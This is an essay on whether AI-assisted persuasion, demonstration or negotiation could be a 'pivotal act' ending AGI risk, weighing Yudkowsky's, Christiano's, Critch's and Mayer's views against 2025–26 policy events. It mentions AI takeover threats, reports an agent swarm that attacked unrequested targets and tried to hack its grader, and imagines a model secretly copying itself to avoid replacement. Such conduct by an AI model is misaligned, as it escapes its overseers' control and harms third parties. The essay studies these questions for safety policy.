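# Can changing minds with AI count as a pivotal act?

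## What a pivotal act is, and how AI might change minds

In writing on the risks of advanced AI, a pivotal act is an action that ends the danger of someone building an AI that destroys humanity's future, or that makes humanity far more likely to survive that danger. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. He explained it in 2015 on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). Most proposed pivotal acts are feats of engineering. The usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. A gentler proposal is to use AI to change what leaders and the public believe, so that they stop the dangerous work themselves. People disagree about whether this could count as a pivotal act, partly because they interpret the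 definition differently and partly because they have different expectations of politics and AI.

### Why one safe AGI is not enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept. Others besides Yudkowsky fear an AI that is both. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of Yudkowsky's case, begins *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity".

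Suppose a careful team builds the first AGI and aligns it correctly, so that it does what the team wants and harms nobody. The chips and know-how behind it still exist, and other teams are close to building their own. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a digest of a long essay by Yudkowsky, locates the difficulty here, because once humanity can make one AGI it can make more, and the later ones may not share human values. The first AGI's safety alone doesn't protect anyone from them, just as one well-run laboratory doesn't protect a city from a careless one that handles the same virus. Somebody has to do something about the other builders, and that action is called a pivotal act.

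The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build a misaligned AGI that causes a global catastrophe, and nothing reliably prevents it. In a fundraising post that also set out its strategy, MIRI (2017) reached the idea by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody yet knows what the best future would look like, so humanity needs a stable period to work it out. People who try to decide this while catastrophe threatens will do so in haste, and some of their decisions will be irreversible. The acute risk period therefore has to end before the stable period can begin.

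MIRI then considered how the period might end. It expected this to require a "risk-mitigating technology", and thought the most likely source was an AGI built with only the abilities needed to carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. This later part of the chain is a forecast, and the earlier part does not depend on it. Governments could provide a stable period just as well as a machine could if they stopped the dangerous work and kept it stopped. MIRI accepted that less likely paths deserved some of the world's effort.

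### The definition and its guard

Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year timescale excludes anything whose effects fade. Human extinction would still matter on that scale, but a recession in 2030 would not.

Until November 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters. An AI seizing the universe was a pivotal event, and so was anything that prevented it. This caused confusion, because a researcher who asked how hard pivotal acts are could get two very different answers. Wrecking the world looks much easier than saving it. The page was then changed, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match what people already meant. Disasters were renamed "existential catastrophes", and "pivotal act" was kept for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by settling a win or by drastically raising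 the odds of one. The older definition also included events that change the conditions under which a win or loss comes about, but the newer one leaves that clause out. This matters for whether changing minds can count as a pivotal act, because a change of opinion mostly alters those conditions.

Arbital also marks the term as "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it. People are tempted to stretch it when their favourite project turns out to matter less than they had hoped, and they argue that it could still be relevant indirectly. Arbital gives the example of a funder who offers grants for AI safety and an applicant who would rather write about robotic trucks putting drivers out of work. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows the world economy, that a slow economy makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build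 AI. Each of these claims may be true, but truck drivers' unemployment is one of a great many things that affect world growth, so its eventual effect on survival is tiny.

So the guard tests whether an act produces something the world would otherwise lack or only adds a little to what many other things also supply. Arbital gives an example that passes. An AI that can build molecular-scale machines scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so each copy gets about 27 years of working time per calendar day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, so the world is not yet safe. But their chances are far better than those of fifty ordinary researchers racing everyone else at normal speed, and the copies would not exist without the AI.

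One of the pools that Arbital warns against is "friendliness of nations toward each other", which makes it harder to count changing minds as a pivotal act. An AI that left the world's diplomats somewhat better disposed to one another would fall short for the same reason as the paper on truck drivers. To qualify, the change of mind would itself have to stop the other builders.

### The deck of cards

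Arbital compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. The deal continues until an ace or some other card stops it. A chess program or a voice assistant is a lower card, which may be useful and may make its owners rich but doesn't stop the deal.

If a shuffled deck holds R red aces and B black ones, the first ace to appear is red with probability R/(R + B). With one red ace and nine black, the chance of a good outcome is 10%, whether the deck holds forty other cards or four thousand. Adding lower cards or dealing 1% more slowly delays the first ace but has no effect on its colour, so the delay helps only if somebody uses the time to replace black aces with red ones.

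A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be, in Arbital's words, "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Another card, the joker, permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. Arbital counts it as enormously significant but doesn't call it good, presumably because never having a safe superintelligence would also be a loss.

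An international agreement to stop dealing is hard to place in Arbital's card analogy, because the aces stay in the deck and the players could start dealing again. If only a permanent stop counted, hardly anything in politics would qualify. But Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts is less strict than the joker in its analogy. The list includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, and describes doing so "only temporarily" as the nicer version. So a temporary stop can evidently count if it lasts long enough for something to change the odds.

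### What qualifies and what does not

The other potential pivotal acts on the list are just as drastic. One is to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone without enhancement. Others would use an AGI limited to particular tasks, either to copy human minds into computers and run them at high speed or to develop a molecular technology that leads directly to one of the other acts. Arbital considers two cases borderline: a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of at least 120, and a world government that monitors dangerous technologies.

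Some very large events do not qualify as pivotal acts. Examples include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and developing an extremely expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points but does not work reliably on people who are already very clever. They do not qualify because anyone who could have built a misaligned AGI before the event could still build one afterward.

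Proving the Riemann hypothesis is on the same list, and that example is no longer hypothetical. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he said he found "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).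 Breitner, who wrote one of those programs, calls the proof "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

The danger from misaligned AGI was the same on November 22 as it had been on November 19. Arbital had already described roughly this case in a thought experiment about an AI confined to outputting machine-checkable proofs of theorems that people have chosen beforehand. A computer checks each proof and then discards it. According to Arbital, there was no obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable. Alpöge's proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, and the Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to work that would explain its ideas. By then, most mathematicians had learned only that the theorem is true, which the confined AI could also have told them.

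The proof may matter in another way, as a warning. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether it is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If a government acted on that warning, the effect on the other builders would come from the government's change of mind rather than from the mathematics itself.

### Argument, demonstration and negotiation

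In a list of his agreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano expects no strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year. Even with a consensus, he sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. Changing minds would therefore have to produce both an earlier consensus and a useful response to it. AI could help with this in at least three ways.

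**Argument.** An AI can make the case for a halt in words. For example, a prime minister's advisers might be split over whether to support one. The AI could read their memoranda and find that the main objection assumes inspectors could never locate large stocks of chips. It could then set out the evidence on that point and answer the minister's questions over several evenings. The difficulty is knowing whether to trust the AI's case. Mathematicians can rely on a proof that none of them has read, because independent programs have checked it. Breitner reports that some people still worried in 2026 that an AI might exploit a bug in a checker to get a false proof accepted, though Breitner had seen no AI try this without being asked. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with its own proof of soundness. No such program exists for a case about foreign policy, so the prime minister has to judge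 the reasoning, or the AI, unaided.

**Demonstration of danger.** Here the AI supplies evidence. Suppose a laboratory puts a model inside a sealed copy of a company's network and gives it routine work, along with an email saying that staff will replace it that night. A second AI designs the test and searches the records afterwards. If the model copies itself to another server and hides the fact, officials can see what it did, and their own experts can run the test again. A demonstration therefore requires less trust than an argument, but it also proves less. It shows only what one model did in one setting, and an official may reasonably conclude that the laboratory should repair that model, not that everyone should stop.

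**Help in negotiation.** Governments may already believe in the danger and still fail to agree, because each expects the other to cheat or demand too much. Suppose two governments would halt AGI development if each could inspect the other's data centres. One will accept at most twelve inspections a year and the other insists on at least eight, but neither will reveal its limit for fear of being held to it. Both tell an AI mediator their limits in confidence. The AI reports that a deal is possible, proposes ten inspections a year and drafts the rules for them. This changes each government's view of what the other will sign, without changing its view of AGI.

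### Three separate questions

Whether any of this could be a pivotal act depends on three things, and a scheme that fails on one of them fails altogether.

Changing minds with AI would meet Arbital's definition of a pivotal act only if it drastically raised the odds of survival and people could trace the improvement to it. A small contribution to general goodwill would not qualify.

A change won by persuasion might not last. Persuasion leaves in place the chips and knowledge needed to build AI, and a government that changed its mind once can do so again. MIRI's stable period has to be long enough for people to learn what they do not yet know.

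*Could a safe AI do it?* Arbital treats a version of this as the central question about AI with deliberately limited abilities. It asks which pivotal act could be done by an AI that is much safer to build because it does that act and not certain other things. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps is safe, and so, in Arbital's example, is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither will end the acute risk period. Changing minds appeals partly because of the hope that talking takes less power than engineering, so the AI could be passively safe, meaning too weak to do great harm even if its goals were wrong.

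## The case that persuasion fails because everyone can still build AGI

A government that turns against AGI still has its chips and its engineers, and so do its rivals. Yudkowsky built an argument on this in 2022, in the long essay where he listed his reasons for expecting AGI to end in ruin. Point 4 of the list explains why humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI. Point 5 explains why a careful team can't build something weak and harmless and then "declare victory". Neither point is mainly about persuasion, but together they supply most of a case against it:

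1. The means of building AGI are widespread. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers constantly improve the algorithms and publish them.
2. As chips and algorithms improve, ever weaker actors become able to build AGI, using an ever smaller share of the world's computing power.
3. If the most powerful actors all hold back together, they delay the day when somebody builds a misaligned AGI. They do not cancel it, because weaker actors are still catching up.
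4. Persuasion changes what people choose to do and leaves them able to do it.
5. So persuasion can postpone the catastrophe, but it can't end the acute risk period.

The first three steps are Yudkowsky's, and the last two apply them to changing minds. He also roughly estimated that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well.

Persuasion can fail if even one actor remains unconvinced, whether or not that actor means harm, and the number of actors who need convincing keeps rising. If persuasion reduced each capable actor's chance of building AGI in a given year to 5%, the chance that none of six actors would build it that year would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With thirty actors, it would be about 21%. These figures are invented and assume that the actors decide independently. That assumption would not hold under an enforced ban,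 because inspectors and police would also stop actors who remained unconvinced.

Yudkowsky allows that joint restraint would remove the deadline if progress in computer hardware and in computer software both came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". If only chip-making stops advancing, better algorithms will eventually let people build AGI on the chips they already own, and if only algorithms stop improving, cheaper chips will have the same effect. Any country left out of the halt could carry on. The halt would also have to come before dozens of groups had enough computing power, because after that it would achieve little. How long an imperfect halt could last depends on how fast costs fall.

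Yudkowsky grants that politics could end the danger in principle. Governments would have to order a worldwide halt, and they would do so only if enough of their leaders wanted one. His argument therefore leaves success by persuasion possible but very hard, because the people convinced would have to be powerful enough to stop the unconvinced. In 2022 he saw little sign of that. Some organisations with many researchers and a lot of computing power had leaders who "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety".

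If anything, he seems to have underestimated how closely rivals would follow one another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the followers Amodei has in mind are among the best-funded AI developers in the world. Their closeness supports the claim that a leader can't stop the race alone, but it is much weaker evidence that small groups will soon be able to join it.

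### The chatbot on Twitter

Yudkowsky's own example of persuasion is to set GPT-4, OpenAI's then-unreleased language model, loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything, in the hope that the public will reason better. He thought this would be cool but would not prevent Facebook AI Research, Meta's AI lab, from destroying the world six months later. If somebody did manage to stop that lab, "some eager open-source collaborative" could destroy the world a year later.

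Suppose the chatbot works as its makers hope, and millions of people read better arguments than they used to. Before any laboratory stops, those readers have to conclude that AGI is dangerous and care enough to press their politicians to act. The politicians then have to pass a law that applies where the laboratory is, and training continues in the meantime. An open-source project is even harder to stop, since its contributors may live in many countries and have no common management. Yudkowsky contrasts persuasion with burning every GPU, which would stop a laboratory whatever its staff believed.

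The example is too weak to count against persuasion in general, though. A chatbot that argues about everything adds a little to the public's good sense, and Arbital's guard already excludes contributions of that kind. A more serious plan would try to persuade the few hundred officials who could order a halt to do so. Yudkowsky's broader reply to such plans is that no AI weak enough to be safe is strong enough for a pivotal act. Even if he is wrong, officials who accept the danger may still not ban anything.

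### From belief to a ban

Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher who left MIRI for academia around 2017, defended something close to the demonstration route in 2022. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising AI abilities before it reaches AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted that they were possible or worrying. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't need to plan to force a solution alone at the last minute with an extremely powerful AI.

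John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked Critch how such a demonstration would lead the world's governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI, "in a world which does not actually ban gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve or prepare vaccines against it. Another critic dared Critch to get this research banned first, saying this "should be vastly simpler".

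The comparison is discouraging because a ban on these experiments looked like the easier task. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, whether or not a laboratory had caused it. Voters can fear a virus without a theory of machine minds, and no trillion-dollar industry depends on making viruses more dangerous. Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, later asked for one account of how governments behave that both explains why they were funding gain-of-function research and predicts that they would react helpfully to AGI.

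Critch has long argued that ordinary people easily understand the danger from AI. He has tried a short argument, that things smarter than us can outsmart us, on Uber drivers and on academics he happened to meet. But if people are that easy to convince, the world would not need AI to persuade them, and it would still need a way to turn that belief into a ban. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, made a similar point in reply to Critch. He wrote that outsiders might of course recognise the risk, but that what matters is what they do next, and many of them seem to start working on making AI more capable.

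Others on the forum found the analogy with pathogens unconvincing. One commenter pointed out that the United States had already restricted sales of AI chips to China, at great cost and disruption, and had done nothing comparable about pathogens. Another recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had precise models of the nuclear age, but that following his advice would have started a nuclear war. On that view, Critch's failure to explain how governments would come to act is weak evidence that they won't. Gain-of-function research is also a single case, and nobody had compared it with a longer list of dangerous technologies.

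### Gain-of-function research since 2022

The American part of that case has since changed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had prepared for a new Biden administration policy on overseeing risky pathogen research, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

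That order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), went beyond oversight. It told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also called for suspending such federally funded research elsewhere, at least until the new policy was ready. The following month, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced that it was terminating or suspending projects, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

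The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding an experiment that seeks or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. Borderline proposals go to an independent review body. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls this the first explicit prohibition of such research.

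The policy prohibits federal funding of the research. According to its first footnote, stopping all such work by American entities would require further legislation. A working group is to explore how to handle private funding, although the 2025 order had already set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal money. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal funds to adopt equivalent oversight, and the rest of the world to stop. It still permits purely computational design of new pathogens in most cases. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, gave the planned start as mid-November 2026 in its report *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the reviews. The American Society for Microbiology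 has objected that the broad categories will hamper the country's response to outbreaks.

This weakens Wentworth's point only slightly. Nobody can now cite gain-of-function research as proof that governments never turn against a dangerous line of science, because the White House began cutting off the money with a 2025 order, without waiting for Congress. But Wentworth had asked about governments acting jointly to prevent something, and here one government has declined to pay for it. The same measure applied to AI would do almost nothing, because private companies pay to train the most powerful models. The order also came some five years after COVID-19, which it cites as having revealed the risk, and a misaligned AGI might not leave anyone that long to react.

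A ban on AI might be easier to enforce than one on altering viruses, once governments had agreed on it, because a small laboratory can alter a virus, whereas training a leading AI model takes data centres that are hard to hide. The record on pathogens is mainly evidence about whether governments would agree to a ban at all, and it suggests that they act late and start with the work they already fund.

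### People who accept the danger and build anyway

Some of the people who believe most strongly in the danger have responded by building AI. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI on the theory that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom once asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he still did his research if he thought governments would use AI to terrorise people. Hinton skipped the usual justifications and admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since, so a change of mind can change what one person does, but Google continued to develop AI after he left.

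By 2026 such beliefs were common inside the leading companies. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the results. The signatories did not announce that they would stop work, and they wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

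Two months later Amodei called for a slower pace himself. One of his two reasons was an incident at OpenAI that amounted to an unplanned demonstration of danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

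This is about the best evidence anyone could ask for that demonstrations can change minds. Yet Amodei made clear that pacing does not mean halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

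RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the reasoning with numbers. Suppose a careful company thinks the risk of disaster is 20% if it builds advanced AI quickly, and 40% if it drops out and a rival gets there instead. Let *q* be the chance that its stopping would lead everyone else to stop, and assume a universal stop carries no risk. Dropping out then leaves a risk of (1 − *q*) × 40%. That is lower than 20% only if *q* is more than one half, so a company that expects its rivals to carry on will build.

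A more frightening argument might not change this. If an AI convinced the company that everything was twice as dangerous, the two risks would become 40% and 80%, and *q* would still have to exceed one half. The decision changes if the company no longer thinks it is safer than its rivals, or comes to expect them to stop too. The calculation is crude, since it leaves out the benefits of AI and treats the rivals' speed as independent of what the company does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the last assumption, arguing that Anthropic induces the others to race by racing toward superintelligence itself.

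### What one company's restraint buys

Anthropic did hold back a little. In the second essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race.

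The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, ran the six-week delay through its model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the company can presumably start in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

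Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones.

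| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
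| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The figures all come from the same family of models, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The estimates for the waits also assume that developers keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, these estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but after the promise of 14 days he changed that to 85.

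This is an imperfect test of persuasion. Amodei accepts that AI is dangerous but not that stopping is the answer, so Anthropic is at best half persuaded. The delay may also have benefits beyond the number of days gained, if the weights become harder to steal or the next model is better aligned. But even a fully persuaded Anthropic would not add much more delay by itself. If it shut down tomorrow, its American rivals would usually catch up within a few months, by Amodei's own account.

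Lifland accepts most of this and still wants to change governments' minds. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is far too short to allow that. So he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

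## The case that a lasting political agreement is what ends the danger

A misaligned AGI can destroy humanity's future only if some actor is able to build it and decides to. Burning every GPU would remove the ability, but an agreement that every capable actor kept would make the world just as safe for as long as it lasted, because nobody would decide to build one. People who take this position can accept most of Yudkowsky's argument. They agree that persuasion leaves the GPUs in place, but the GPUs do no harm while nobody uses them to build AGI.

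Much of everyday safety depends on people not doing harm they are capable of. Almost any adult could set fire to a neighbour's house, but arson is rare because few people want to commit it and the police catch some of those who do. A town can recover from an occasional fire, but humanity might not survive a single misaligned AGI. The agreement would therefore have to bind every actor capable of building AGI, and it would have to last until people had learned to build AGI safely or had found another way to end the danger.

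Persuasion would not have to reach everyone who could build AGI, because a government that decides to stop AGI can close data centres, control chip sales and prosecute people who carry on. The claim that persuasion leaves capabilities unchanged is therefore false of a president who can send inspectors, though it is true of a student who reads a good argument on Twitter. If a few governments control the supply of advanced chips, far fewer people have to be persuaded than could build AGI.

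In a LessWrong comment on Mayer's explainer *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, one reader wrote that people could achieve a pivotal act "simply by durably changing a great many people's minds". The commenter imagined a misaligned AI that tries to take over the world, kills thousands or even millions of people and narrowly fails. The major powers are so alarmed that they ban further AI development and threaten force against any government that breaks the ban. (The commenter added that causing this deliberately would be an incredibly dumb idea.) Mayer replied that governments which had watched an AI nearly win would more likely try to build their own, believing that others were rushing and that they could do it better. He put the chance of the ban at probably less than 10%. That figure is a guess, but the problem he raises is real, because a near-takeover would also show governments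 how powerful AI is.

### Destroyed chips can be rebuilt

Even burning all the GPUs, which seems to avoid politics, would leave the problem of how people respond. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend it, and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would take. Another commenter on Mayer's explainer pointed out that an AI that melted the GPUs and then shut itself down would not have performed a pivotal act, because people would just build more. The AI would have to keep melting them while their owners tried to stop it. Either the world's governments would have to accept what it was doing, or it would have to be very hard to stop.

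A critic in the LessWrong debate over Critch's proposals argued that every government would treat the team behind the AI as an enemy, so the team would need an AI able to defeat every army. To keep society from collapsing, the team would then have to govern the world itself or persuade existing governments to cooperate. The critic concluded that acting alone was not obviously easier than convincing governments from the start. A defender of pivotal acts suggested tiny machines that destroy GPUs, do little else and are extremely hard to eradicate. The critic thought people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU.

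If governments have to accept the act, changing their minds is part of it. If the AI has to subdue them, the plan requires an AI that can conquer the world, the kind everyone in this debate fears. Advocates of physical acts also can't dismiss persuasion for leaving people free to start again, since their own example has the same weakness. This doesn't prove that politics would be enough by itself, because chip factories take years to build, and governments deciding whether to replace their chips would be in a very different position from governments deciding whether to give them up.

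### Christiano on force and influence

In the fifth of his listed disagreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and by convincingly demonstrating the risk from unaligned AI. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. For example, if trustworthy AIs have already fixed most of the security holes in the world's software, a rogue AI has fewer computers to seize. None of these contributions has to be decisive alone, and Christiano thinks the search for a single decisive act leads to unrealistic stories about the future. Critch's "pivotal process" is a similar idea, in which many institutions bring about the change in many steps.

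The sixth disagreement is about force. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, one AI laboratory gains overwhelming power and uses it for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano objects that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world covertly and how effectively governments would respond. A person would have to be extremely confident about the details of politics to prefer this route to ordinary policy influence, and Christiano saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify that confidence.

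Christiano accepts that restricting computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks the chance of it is much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival. To use invented numbers, if that estimate is 1% and the chance of political success is 5%, the political route would usually fail but would still be the better bet. This argument works only against someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. Christiano himself put the risk of losing control to misaligned AI at about 20%, so he had less need of a desperate plan.

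His optimism has limits. In his list of agreements, he calls it wishful thinking to look at a story of catastrophe and say "we wouldn't let that happen", because humanity can fail at very basic challenges, especially new ones. A reader with some experience of how governments work agreed, but saw a decent chance of a somewhat productive response. The reader cited the early months of COVID-19, when governments ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. That range is less comforting for a halt than for a pandemic, because a country that handles a virus well mostly protects its own people, while a country that bans AGI is still exposed to AGI built elsewhere.

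### Institutions that could do the job

Mayer objects to people who hear "pivotal act" and imagine an AI taking over the world. A powerful global institution that could effectively regulate AI would count, as would anything else that worked, even eating ten bananas in a minute. Mayer also criticises people who distrust pivotal acts but feel hopeful about regulation, as if regulation needed no great control over the world. Any institution that reliably kept everyone from building AGI would be extremely powerful.

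One of Mayer's examples, which involves no central authority, is an article so clear and widely shared that everyone who reads it understands alignment too well to build a misaligned AGI by accident. When a commenter asked about people who might build one on purpose, Mayer replied that the article would have to reach everyone who might otherwise make the mistake, now and in the future, and that none of them could want a misaligned AGI. He added that even if some people did want one, such widespread public understanding might produce effective regulation. This means that the article too would probably have to lead to an institution.

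*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023) makes a related argument that the world needs such an institution even if somebody solves alignment, because an aligned AI doesn't stop careless people from running an unaligned one. Since the leading laboratories do not appear to be planning a pivotal act, rules would have to keep dangerous AI away from everyone who can't handle it safely. Rules strong enough to exclude almost everyone could also exclude the leading laboratories, which would amount to a pause. If governments could sustain the pause, humanity would survive without ever solving alignment. On this argument, survival depends on the rules, though people can still reasonably work on alignment for the sake of cures and economic growth.

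Two commenters objected to this. One thought that a properly aligned AI could protect the world by itself. It could expand industry into space, block biological weapons and find software flaws before attackers did, so that any later rival would start hopelessly behind. In that case a ban is needed only if alignment fails. The essay's writer accepts that this is possible but expects attack to prove easier than defence. The other commenter feared that a regime able to guarantee that nobody ever builds AGI would have to be more stable than any state in history, and could turn the same surveillance on dissidents. The writer answered that the laboratories themselves propose rules to keep almost everyone else from building AGI, and that these would need nearly the same enforcement. If so, the danger is hard to avoid, but it could still be large.

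### What would have to convince people

The commenter who trusted aligned AI also advised anyone who wants a ban that the biggest barrier is doubt about how large the risk of misalignment is. If the risk is high, research that demonstrates this may be their most effective tool. But the essayist who wrote on regulation had found in public debates that most people readily believed an AI might not share their goals, and doubted instead that it would soon be powerful enough to take over. The commenter replied that everyone would see AI growing more powerful, and that this would strengthen both the fear of disaster and the wish to get AI first.

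If that is right, a demonstration that merely impresses officials could make matters worse. It would have to show that the people who build the AI can't control it, so that officials see owning it as dangerous rather than advantageous. Mayer suggests using AI to produce this kind of evidence, either through rigorous mathematics or through experiments in which particular failures occur. He thinks mistaken warnings would do relatively little harm. If half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, people would take some unnecessary precautions, whereas a single false assurance of safety could kill everyone. But an official who has acted on several false alarms may ignore the next warning. Mayer admits that an AI able to explain why alignment is hard might already be dangerous.

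### How hard is the politics?

In late 2021, Richard Ngo, whose job was to devise plans for governing AI, argued with Yudkowsky in an online conversation moderated by Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI. At the end of the published discussion, Soares gave a quick diagnosis of why they still disagreed. He saw two cruxes, points on which a change of view would change the conclusion. One was whether AI systems would pass quickly from harmless to frightening as they became able to reason about anything. The other was how easy it would be to end the acute risk period by politics or by "nonscary AI systems alone".

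The second crux is how difficult it would be to get everyone to decide not to build AGI. Yudkowsky could accept that such a decision would end the danger, and Ngo could accept that it would have to be universal. But Ngo expected agreement to become easier as the technology became better understood. Before modern machine learning, progress seemed to depend mainly on algorithms, and nobody would have thought of limiting computing power. By 2021 that had become one of the more promising options. He also thought that the United States and China could put enough pressure on other countries to keep them from leading in AI. For example, he expected that Britain would have given way if it had seriously tried to block Google's purchase of DeepMind and Washington had seriously objected.

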